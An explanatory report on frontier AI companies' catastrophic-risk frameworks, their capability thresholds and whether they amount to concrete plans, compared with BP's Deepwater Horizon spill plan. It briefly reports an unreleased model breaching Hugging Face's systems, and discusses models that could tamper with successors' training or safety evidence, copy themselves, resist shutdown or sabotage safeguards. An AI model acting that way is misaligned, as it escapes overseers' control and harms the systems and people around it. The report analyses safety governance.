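# Catastrophic-risk plans of AI developers and governments, and the gap between stated concern and action

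## What the plans are and where they came from

Since 2023, companies that train the most capable AI models have published documents on how they will keep those models from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers uses the term "safety and security framework" for such a document. They all have the same purpose, so this report calls them all "frameworks". In each, a company describes how it looks for catastrophic risk in its models and what it does if it finds any.

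Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of mass death or very large damage from one cause. Companies describe it differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI wrote of "catastrophic risks" in *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and of "severe harm" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the phrase "severe risks". Many governments share the worry and have written their own strategies. But it is easier to warn of damage on this scale than to arrange to prevent it, and companies put their arrangements in writing mainly in frameworks.

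### The working vocabulary

A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's consent and can try to train its safety habits out of it. Theft of weights is therefore a standard worry. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, and eleven of them contain security measures for the weights. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.)

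An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of its 2025 models, helped novices with biological weapons tasks, and separately tested how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen. Developers compare such results with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards.

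A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk. Anthropic's current safeguards against biological and chemical misuse include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), exemptions from that screening for trusted users, and bounties for outsiders who find a way around the screening. Other safeguards protect a company from its own staff. Google's latest framework recommends background checks for people with sensitive access and dedicated teams to watch for insider threats.

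Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In research, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, outsiders get access. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident that the model will behave as intended. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

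An AI model can be dangerous before its release. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A framework that applied only to public releases would not have covered this breach. OpenAI has since restructured its research systems to cut frontier training off from the live internet, and it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

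### Four dangers

Most frameworks are built around a short list of ways in which a model could contribute to disaster.

The most widely shared concern is biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic distinguishes two cases. In the first, a model helps people with no more than an undergraduate science degree make an existing weapon. In the second, a well-funded team uses a model in place of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need to recruit to design a new weapon. The effects of such a weapon could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

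The next risk is cyberattack, and AI models already have the capability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index reports that in testing, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. The model also wrote working exploits without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

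Automated AI research is a more indirect danger. A model that can do the work of AI researchers might speed up AI development. Anthropic tracks this ability because every other threat on its list could then develop very quickly. Developers would also have less time to adapt safeguards designed for one generation of models to the next.

The last is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. According to Anthropic, the nearest version of this problem is inside AI companies, where a model that staff rely on heavily could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

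The frameworks cover the four threats unevenly. METR's December comparison lists the threats in each of the twelve frameworks. By a count from that list, eleven address biological or chemical weapons, ten address cyberattack and six address automated AI research. Only Naver and xAI listed loss of control by name. However, Google DeepMind had a category for misaligned models, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, had one for models that copy themselves and run on their own.

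That changed in 2026, at least among the largest developers. Anthropic's policy now has an entry for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. OpenAI (2026) covers loss of control in a new document written around legal requirements, and the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with provisions on it too. European rules probably contributed to this change. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that the code requires companies to manage four risks by default: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

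### From one framework to twelve

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes that first version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI followed with a "beta" framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published the third on 17 May 2024.

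Later that month, at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more companies signed afterwards.

The promise did produce documents. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published them, nine more than before Seoul. The December edition lists the same twelve, though several companies revised their documents in between.

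Since then, developers have mainly revised their plans. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to carrying out the industry-wide part alone. In April, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with a renamed document, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as "significantly updated and more rigorous".

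OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. Much of the text dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No finished rewrite had come to light by late 2026. In November OpenAI described practices it had adopted since the summer, including safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe). The latest published framework was still the April 2025 version, which suggests that a company's practices can go beyond its written plan as well as fall short of it.

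Legal requirements have meanwhile led Anthropic and OpenAI to publish second frameworks while keeping their older ones. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with a California statute, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 addresses both Californian and European requirements. Google DeepMind appears to have kept everything in one document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, tentatively welcomes this choice, arguing that a split into two documents was unnecessary.

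### Who has published

Twelve of the twenty signatories have frameworks by METR's count. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six others that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither document as a framework for severe risk.

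The table gives the latest version with a known date. Where a company has no framework, the date is that of the last check.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Document | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| | | Frontier Compliance Framework | First | December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Preparedness Framework | 2 (rewrite under way) | 15 April 2025 |
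| | | Frontier Governance Framework | First | 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Yes | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Successor to Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 8 April 2026 |
| xAI | Yes | Risk Management Framework | Successor to a draft of February 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Frontier Governance Framework | Unconfirmed | By March 2025 |
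| Amazon | Yes | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Unconfirmed | By March 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Unconfirmed | By March 2025 |
| Cohere | Yes | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Unconfirmed | February 2025 |
| G42 | Yes | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Unconfirmed | By March 2025 |
| Magic | Yes | AGI Readiness Policy | Unconfirmed | By March 2025 |
| Naver | Yes | AI Safety Framework | Unconfirmed | By March 2025 |
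| IBM | Yes | Summary of governance practices only | – | December 2025 |
| Samsung | Yes | On-device AI Safety Framework only | – | December 2025 |
| Mistral | Yes | No full framework published | – | June 2026 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | None published | – | June 2026 |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | None published | – | December 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No | None published | – | June 2026 |
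| Alibaba Cloud | No | None published | – | June 2026 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | 1.0 | July 2025 |

Some rows are more reliable than others. The top four are based on the companies' own pages. The date for xAI comes from a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025). A later version may exist, because the institute's 2026 index lists xAI among the companies that updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. For the seven companies from Microsoft to Naver, the date shows only that a framework was public by then, and any of these companies may have revised its framework during 2026.

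The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, states that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have no safety framework. It recommends that Mistral publish "a full safety framework", so Mistral may already have a partial one, or one that only European regulators have seen. No source later than METR's index settles whether 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute has a framework, and new legal duties could have led any of them to produce one since.

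Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute and signed nothing at Seoul, but it still published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. Neither METR's list nor the Future of Life Institute's index includes the laboratory, so a reader who relied on those two sources would conclude that no Chinese developer had written a framework.

A company with a blank in the table may still have taken some precautions. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", but attributes Z.ai's rating more to Chinese regulation than to the company's own initiative.

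A company's entry in the table is weak evidence that it has a plan for catastrophe. Cohere's framework is mostly about harm to its business customers, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. Of the twelve frameworks METR covers, nine contain capability thresholds and eight contain conditions for halting development, so a company can publish a framework and leave out the parts that would constrain it. Publishing a framework also doesn't show that a company follows it. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewed five signatories that had published frameworks, it could not establish how far Google DeepMind and Meta had put theirs into practice.

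Three questions apply to any company or government that warns of catastrophe: does it have a plan, is the plan good, and does it follow the plan?

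## What counts as a concrete plan

In this report, a concrete plan is a document in which an institution commits to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. It also names who decides, provides the means to act, sets a deadline, and lets outsiders check whether the institution kept its commitment.

Much of what companies and governments publish about AI catastrophe is not a concrete plan. A statement of concern warns of a danger but commits nobody to anything. Principles describe good conduct in general, without naming events that would trigger a specific action. A research agenda lists what researchers hope to find out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve frameworks for SaferAI, found that companies typically offered research directions instead of measures against loss of control. A pledge may only promise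 a plan later, as the Seoul pledge to publish frameworks did. A law imposes duties on others. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to have a framework but is not itself a plan.

The definition gives six tests. They are this report's own and have no official standing.

1. Trigger: could an outsider recognise the condition that sets the plan in motion? "Severe risk" fails unless the plan also gives some way to tell when a risk is severe.
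2. Action: does the institution say what it will do? "We will delay the release" passes and "we may consider a delay" does not. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" in most frameworks, even for steps as large as pausing development.
3. Decision-maker: does a particular person, post or committee have the authority to act?
4. Resources: do the staff, money and equipment exist, or does a budget provide for them?
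5. Date: is there a deadline? It can be a day in the calendar or an event that the institution cannot overlook, such as the release of a model.
6. Outside check: can someone who does not answer to the institution find out whether it did what it promised?

A document that passes all six is concrete. It may still be a bad plan.

How far an institution has taken its plan also matters. A plan is published if outsiders can read it, and adopted if the institution's leadership has made it official policy and staff have duties under it. It is binding if somebody can penalise the institution for departing from it. It is rehearsed if staff have acted it out under realistic conditions and fixed whatever went wrong.

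None of these steps guarantees the next. A company can publish a document that its engineers never open, or hold private crisis exercises on a plan that no outsider has read. Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. This covers publication, adoption and binding force, but not rehearsal. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, which makes the requirement less binding.

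### Why a document can govern nothing

Sociologists were studying plans that organisations adopt but do not use long before AI companies wrote any plans. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society regards them as proper. A safety department or a written policy brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it improves the work. But following such rules strictly can interfere with the work, so organisations let their practice diverge from their formal structure, which the paper calls decoupling. Goals become vague and inspections become ceremonial. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on how many they cure.

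Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly in organisations whose output is hard to appraise. If a factory makes bad shoes, customers notice. Nobody can observe whether a plan works for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so catastrophe planning seems very prone to decoupling. Meyer and Rowan thought that the people involved often act in good faith, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

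*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a rule but doesn't follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but the rule doesn't serve its purpose. For example, a company could run every biological test in its framework on time and report the results honestly, yet still learn little about the danger if the tests are poor predictors of whether a novice could make a weapon.

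Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling the more prevalent and consequential of the two kinds. They expect organisations where it occurs to grow more complex internally, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals. Anthropic's nine versions of its policy would fit the prediction of perpetual reform, but they would fit honest learning equally well.

Businesses sometimes adopt policies that they don't carry out, which researchers call decoupling. Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* followed large American corporations that adopted programmes to buy back their own shares at a time when outsiders wanted proof of control over managers. Some companies bought the shares, but others left their programmes largely symbolic. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinationals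 and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some decoupling was intentional, and some emerged when parts of a firm responded without coordination. So a gap between a company's framework and its conduct does not by itself prove bad faith.

The institutions that demand plans may not be sincere either. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions decoupling theory's usual assumption that policymakers are sincere. A government that mainly wants to look as if it has acted might be satisfied with a document alone.

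### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a melting reactor and delivering the post after a nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents" and argued that organisations use such plans to convince audiences that experts have a dangerous system under control, although nobody has the experience to justify the claim.

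The idea came to Clarke after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, as he recalled in the interview *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. In the public library of Valdez, Alaska, where the oil pipeline ends, he found that the town had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have plans, and they gave exact figures. For one spill of 4,000 barrels, planners assumed that 1,600 would reach the shore and that crews would recover 1,500 of those. Clarke counted a spill response as successful if it recovered 20% of the oil, and he wrote that no response on open water had ever done so. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in fairly closed waters, where a clean-up can work, and applied them to large spills with little change.

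Guillén (2001), reviewing the book in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, explains why this is tempting. By treating a rare disaster as a large version of a familiar one, managers turn an uncertainty they cannot measure into a risk they can call acceptable. Electricity companies, for instance, based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked after storms and floods. Guillén also thinks Clarke wavers on the important question of whether fantasy documents affect daily work. In parts of the book they seem to have no effect, while near the end they make people less vigilant and so increase the danger. Guillén suspects the second view is right but finds it poorly supported. Clarke does not dismiss planning altogether, and he describes disasters that realistic plans made less severe.

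### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well for BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven crew members died, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. More than four million barrels of oil escaped.

Federal rules required BP to have a plan for oil spills. Its *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) opens with a 116-page "quick guide" that includes forms, a chart for estimating the volume of a slick from its colour, and the telephone number of a Houston firm that can predict at any hour where oil will drift. An appendix covers worst cases. Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010), a post on an environmental law blog, reports that BP had considered a blowout of up to 250,000 barrels a day at an exploratory well, which is more than anyone believed was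 escaping from Macondo. Clarke had guessed during the spill that BP "never modeled anything close to a worst case". He seems to have been wrong about this, because BP had estimated the size of a worse blowout than the one that happened, though its response still failed.

BP claimed in the plan that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. According to IADC's *BP's Role*, a page from a drilling contractors' association, the highest estimates of the flow from Macondo were about a tenth of that, yet the contractors still quickly fell behind. The table applies the six tests to the plan.

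| Test | On paper, June 2009 | In the spill, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any indication of an oil spill | An explosion left no doubt |
| Action | Locate, measure and track the oil, and call out the clean-up contractors | No tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except months of drilling a relief well |
| Decision-maker | A named manager with authority over the document, and defined command roles | BP staff sometimes supervised federal responders, and the shared command caused some confusion |
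| Resources | Contractors with a claimed capacity of nearly 500,000 barrels a day | Far too little capacity |
| Date | Survey flights at first light; next review of the plan in June 2011 | The well blew out 14 months before the review |
| Outside check | Federal approval | The government turned out to be unprepared too |

BP's oil spill response plan does well on paper. It fails mainly on action, and a reader would have had to know something about deepwater wells to notice. PEER, a watchdog group for public employees, complained in its press release *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* that the plan had no information on coping with a deepwater blowout. The federal government had approved the plan despite this omission, and even though it listed walruses among the sensitive wildlife of the Gulf, where there are none.

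BP's rivals were no better prepared. According to a Washington Post report quoted by Oil Change International, a campaign group, the same small Texas subcontractor had written the plans of five oil companies. Four of the plans mentioned walruses, and three gave the telephone number of a marine scientist who had died in 2005. Meyer and Rowan had predicted that organisations in one industry would end up with similar formal structures, and these five near-identical plans are an extreme case.

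The Deepwater Horizon inquiry's staff found that the government, BP and the industry had been badly unprepared before the blowout, even though many people had recognised the potential for trouble (Los Angeles Times, *BP, government praised for inventive response to oil spill*, 2010). When the staff surveyed five major oil companies about their investment in clean-up technology, they struggled to determine what resources, if any, the companies had committed (Legal Planet, *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides*, 2010). But they praised how quickly BP developed new containment devices and federal scientists established real oversight. The final report concluded that neither industry nor government had prepared adequately for the risks of deepwater drilling, but that they "can and must" do so (Rusch, *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*).

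A review for the Coast Guard helps explain why so many people trusted such plans. The national response system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year. That record was good evidence that it could handle ordinary spills, but almost no evidence that it could handle an uncontrolled well a mile underwater. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating its success in blocking everyday misuse as proof that it could contain a model working against it.

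Staff at nuclear power stations, by contrast, rehearse their emergency plans. In the United States, federal rules require a full exercise at each site every two years, in which plant staff and local authorities act out an accident and federal officials evaluate their performance. The first drill would probably expose an outdated detail such as a dead scientist's telephone number.

But a drill tests only what people can act out. Clarke classed the plan to evacuate Long Island after a reactor accident as a fantasy, and no exercise moves hundreds of thousands of frightened people along real roads. Guillén questions whether emergency workers would stay at their posts or go home to their families, and a drill can't show that either. Rehearsals are good evidence about alarms, equipment and command, but much weaker evidence about how people would behave in a disaster nobody has been through.

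### Four hard cases

Cohere's framework deals mostly with ordinary harms. In METR's comparison, it has security measures, deployment safeguards and accountability provisions, but no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or release. According to Stelling and colleagues, it also mentions a role close to that of a chief risk officer but doesn't describe it in detail. Some of this may be a good plan for protecting business customers from insecure code. It fails the first test as a plan for catastrophe, because it gives outsiders no way to tell that the danger has arrived. A plan is concrete only in relation to a particular danger, so asking whether Cohere has a plan makes little sense unless the danger is specified.

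IBM summarised the governance practices it already had. The summary may describe work that staff actually do, which is more than some frameworks offer. But it is not a plan for catastrophic risk, because it has no trigger that would commit IBM to do anything differently if its models become more dangerous.

A secret plan is harder to judge because the tests for a recognisable trigger and an outside check both require an outsider to have read it. That outsider can be a regulator. Companies that sign the European code of practice must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a company like Mistral could have a plan that passes all six tests without any journalist having seen it. Where even a regulator has seen nothing, the fair entry is "unverified", because outsiders don't know enough to write "none" and taking the company's word would make the tests pointless.

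The most common of these cases is a promise to develop safeguards later. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, committed to developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities "prior to deploying frontier coding models". That promise has an action and a deadline, and the deadline is an event that Magic could hardly overlook. In passages that METR reproduces, Magic also gives illustrative levels of ability that would require strong safeguards, such as being able to help a malicious non-expert make a viable pandemic agent. But Magic left for later the detailed tests that would show whether a model had reached such a level.

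Stelling and colleagues found that companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, which leaves outsiders with little to assess until the risk has materialised. Meyer and Rowan listed promises of reform among the ways organisations cope with structures that don't fit their work, but they saw a drawback, since an organisation that makes such a promise concedes that its present structure is inadequate. A promise of later safeguards therefore passes the tests for a concrete plan only as a plan to make a plan.

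### Whether detailed plans are premature

Many people in the field would say that companies are vague because nobody yet knows enough to be exact. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its framework by saying that they leave "important flexibility" while understanding of frontier risks is still "nascent and evolving". A threshold that looks sensible this year may turn out to measure the wrong ability, and staff who had to follow it would waste effort on a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks low marks but said this may be natural in such a young field.

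Clarke's work supports this argument more strongly than its defenders usually claim. The Alaskan planners were extremely precise, but their precision was a fantasy because they had no experience to base it on. AI companies would repeat the mistake if they published the exact percentage of attacks their safeguards would stop without experience to support the number. The Macondo response also supports the argument, since BP and the government improvised well without a usable plan.

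Even so, the argument applies only to thresholds, risk estimates and safeguards against problems that nobody has yet faced, not to naming the person who can stop a release, setting aside staff or letting an outsider inspect the records. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow such practices from other industries, while analyzing AI risk may need methods that researchers are still developing. They add that once one company has made a commitment, its rivals find it harder to call that commitment "impractical or premature".

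Improvising a response also takes time. Oil flowed from the Macondo well for nearly three months while engineers worked out how to stop it. Some AI disasters might be irreversible, or happen too fast for anyone to learn from the early stages. Inexperience is also only a temporary reason to wait. Clarke points out that a well in the Gulf had blown out in 1979 and leaked for nearly ten months after the same kind of safety device failed, so by 2010 the oil industry had little excuse for being unprepared. Since the breach of Hugging Face, AI companies can no longer fully use inexperience as an excuse when it comes to cyberattacks.

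The best reply to the charge that concrete plans are premature is that a company can write into its plan what evidence would change it, so uncertainty is a poor excuse for having no plan. For example, a company could commit to stronger safeguards if novices using its model outperform novices with a search engine on a set of laboratory tasks, and to replacing that test if experts show that the tasks don't resemble weapons work. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain some provision for updates. But Stelling and colleagues found cases in which companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and they argue that without a log of changes and reasons, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from a commitment. If a company doesn't say beforehand what evidence would change its plan, it can revise the plan for commercial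 convenience as easily as in response to evidence.

### What a company can reasonably keep secret

Some details should stay unpublished. Full details of how a company monitors its users would show attackers what to avoid, and a detailed description of the defences around model weights would help a thief. Test questions about pathogens might teach readers something dangerous. They could also leak into the training data of later models, which would then score well because they had been trained on the answers. Publishing the design of a test for whether a model behaves well when it has no sign that it is being monitored could make the test unreliable.

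These reasons justify keeping methods secret, but not the general trigger, the promised action, the role responsible for the decision or the deadline, none of which would be much use to an attacker. California's statute takes roughly this approach. It lets a developer redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit.

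Having a regulator read a plan confidentially partly substitutes for publishing it, but BP's plan shows the risk of relying on this. Every page of the copy on the House of Representatives' website is marked "Confidential Treatment Requested". Federal officials had approved the plan, and a watchdog group and newspaper reporters later publicised its mention of walruses. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account, in which boards and government agencies also avoid close inspection and accept an organisation's credentials at face value. A company with good reason to withhold the full text can still name who has read it and let those readers publish their own judgement.

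## Capability thresholds that bring a company's plan into effect

Most frameworks require little of a company until one of its models reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes every step from a feared harm to a decision about a model, and its rules on cyberattacks show how the steps connect.

OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In one threat model for cyberattacks, AI removes the bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can carry out, which gives attackers the advantage over defenders.

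The threat model leads to a capability threshold. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it can run a complete operation against reasonably well-defended targets, or can automate both the search for useful vulnerabilities and the attacks on them. It reaches "Critical", the next level up, if it can produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when a user gives it only a goal.

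Before releasing a model, OpenAI staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work by an outside evaluator. It relies on "holistic judgment", so it doesn't decide on the basis of a score alone.

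If the committee finds that a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to meet a security standard during development, to have safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access, and to have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale internally. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Staff then write a report on how harm could still happen, what each safeguard does about it and how well it works. The committee makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight.

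OpenAI's plan has the weakest triggers for the dangers that researchers understand least. It sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five conditions, one of which is that somebody can measure the relevant ability. Models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and models that sabotage their safeguards, don't yet qualify, so OpenAI keeps them on a separate research list. Its listed response to self-copying is to move the danger into the main group, where it would presumably get a threshold.

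### Risk tolerance and the if-then rule

Setting any threshold requires a judgement about how much risk is too much. A company's risk tolerance is the greatest risk it says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for stating it openly. A company that doesn't will still accept some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders will struggle to examine that level. A stated tolerance also makes it obvious when the company later relaxes its standards.

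Nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe directly, so SaferAI's scheme uses two measurable proxies. A key risk indicator is a measure of the level of risk, such as how well novices do on a test with the model's help. A key control indicator is a measure of how strong the safeguards are, such as the share of attacks they stop. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. If the company can't get its safeguards to that level, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

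Some invented numbers show how the pieces fit. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills thousands. Its researchers estimate that once novices can complete 40% of a set of laboratory planning tasks with the model, the chance without safeguards would be 1 in 500. If safeguards stop a fraction *e* of attacks, the remaining chance is

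(1/500) × (1 − *e*).

To bring this down to 1 in 10,000, *e* must be at least 0.95. So if novices complete 40% of the tasks, the safeguards must stop at least 95% of attacks. Stelling and colleagues also want safety margins because dangerous abilities could arrive unexpectedly. A careful company might therefore act when novices complete 30% of the tasks and require safeguards that stop 98% of attacks.

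The estimate of 1 in 500 is harder than the arithmetic because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how many would fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge, and whether success on planning tasks carries over to a real laboratory. Stelling and colleagues found that no company defined its risk tolerance well. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could measure.

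OpenAI's framework states only part of a risk tolerance, because it defines how severe a harm must be but sets no maximum probability. Instead, the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI also says it will identify an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, which is equivalent to a control indicator. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

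OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes preparations to release Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and refusal is only one of several layers of protection. But OpenAI didn't state the refusal rate it required, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% was comfortably enough, barely enough, or too low without the other layers.

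### How the companies' thresholds differ

The table compares six schemes. The wording for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft comes from METR's December 2025 comparison. Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their documents.

| Company | Text | Levels | What puts a model at a level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | High, Critical | High: a significant increase in an existing risk. Critical: a meaningful risk of a threat without precedent | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
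| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0 | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment | The minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route | Security for the weights and safeguards on deployment |
| Anthropic | Version 3, 2026 | A separate description for each threat | For example, helping people with an undergraduate science degree make an existing weapon | Measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of rivals, and others it recommends for the whole industry |
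| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, replaced April 2026 | Moderate, High, Critical | How far the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophic scenario | At Critical, Meta stops development if it can't reduce the risk |
| xAI | August 2025 | Numerical thresholds | Results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks | Procedures that xAI "may utilize" |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Low, Medium, High, Critical | How much the model helps people of different skill levels | The level informs decisions on safeguards and deployment |

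Anthropic changed the second half of the if-then rule in version 3. Version 2.2 paired each threshold with "Required Safeguards" meant to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry. When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic is therefore no longer obliged to install every safeguard it thinks all companies should have.

The second weapons threshold also changed, from giving substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme to replacing world-leading specialists.

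Meta's word "uniquely" made its threshold depend on what other companies had released. If a rival's model already enables an attack, a second model with the same ability doesn't uniquely enable it. This is partly reasonable, since withholding a model achieves less when attackers can use another. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together over time. OpenAI has a narrower version of this rule. It may lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must say so publicly, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival.

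OpenAI's levels may change once it finishes rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new version will combine safeguards for training and deployment. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for the new practices as work in progress. The 2025 version said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September, it applied the same two conditions for cyberattack as in the 2025 version.

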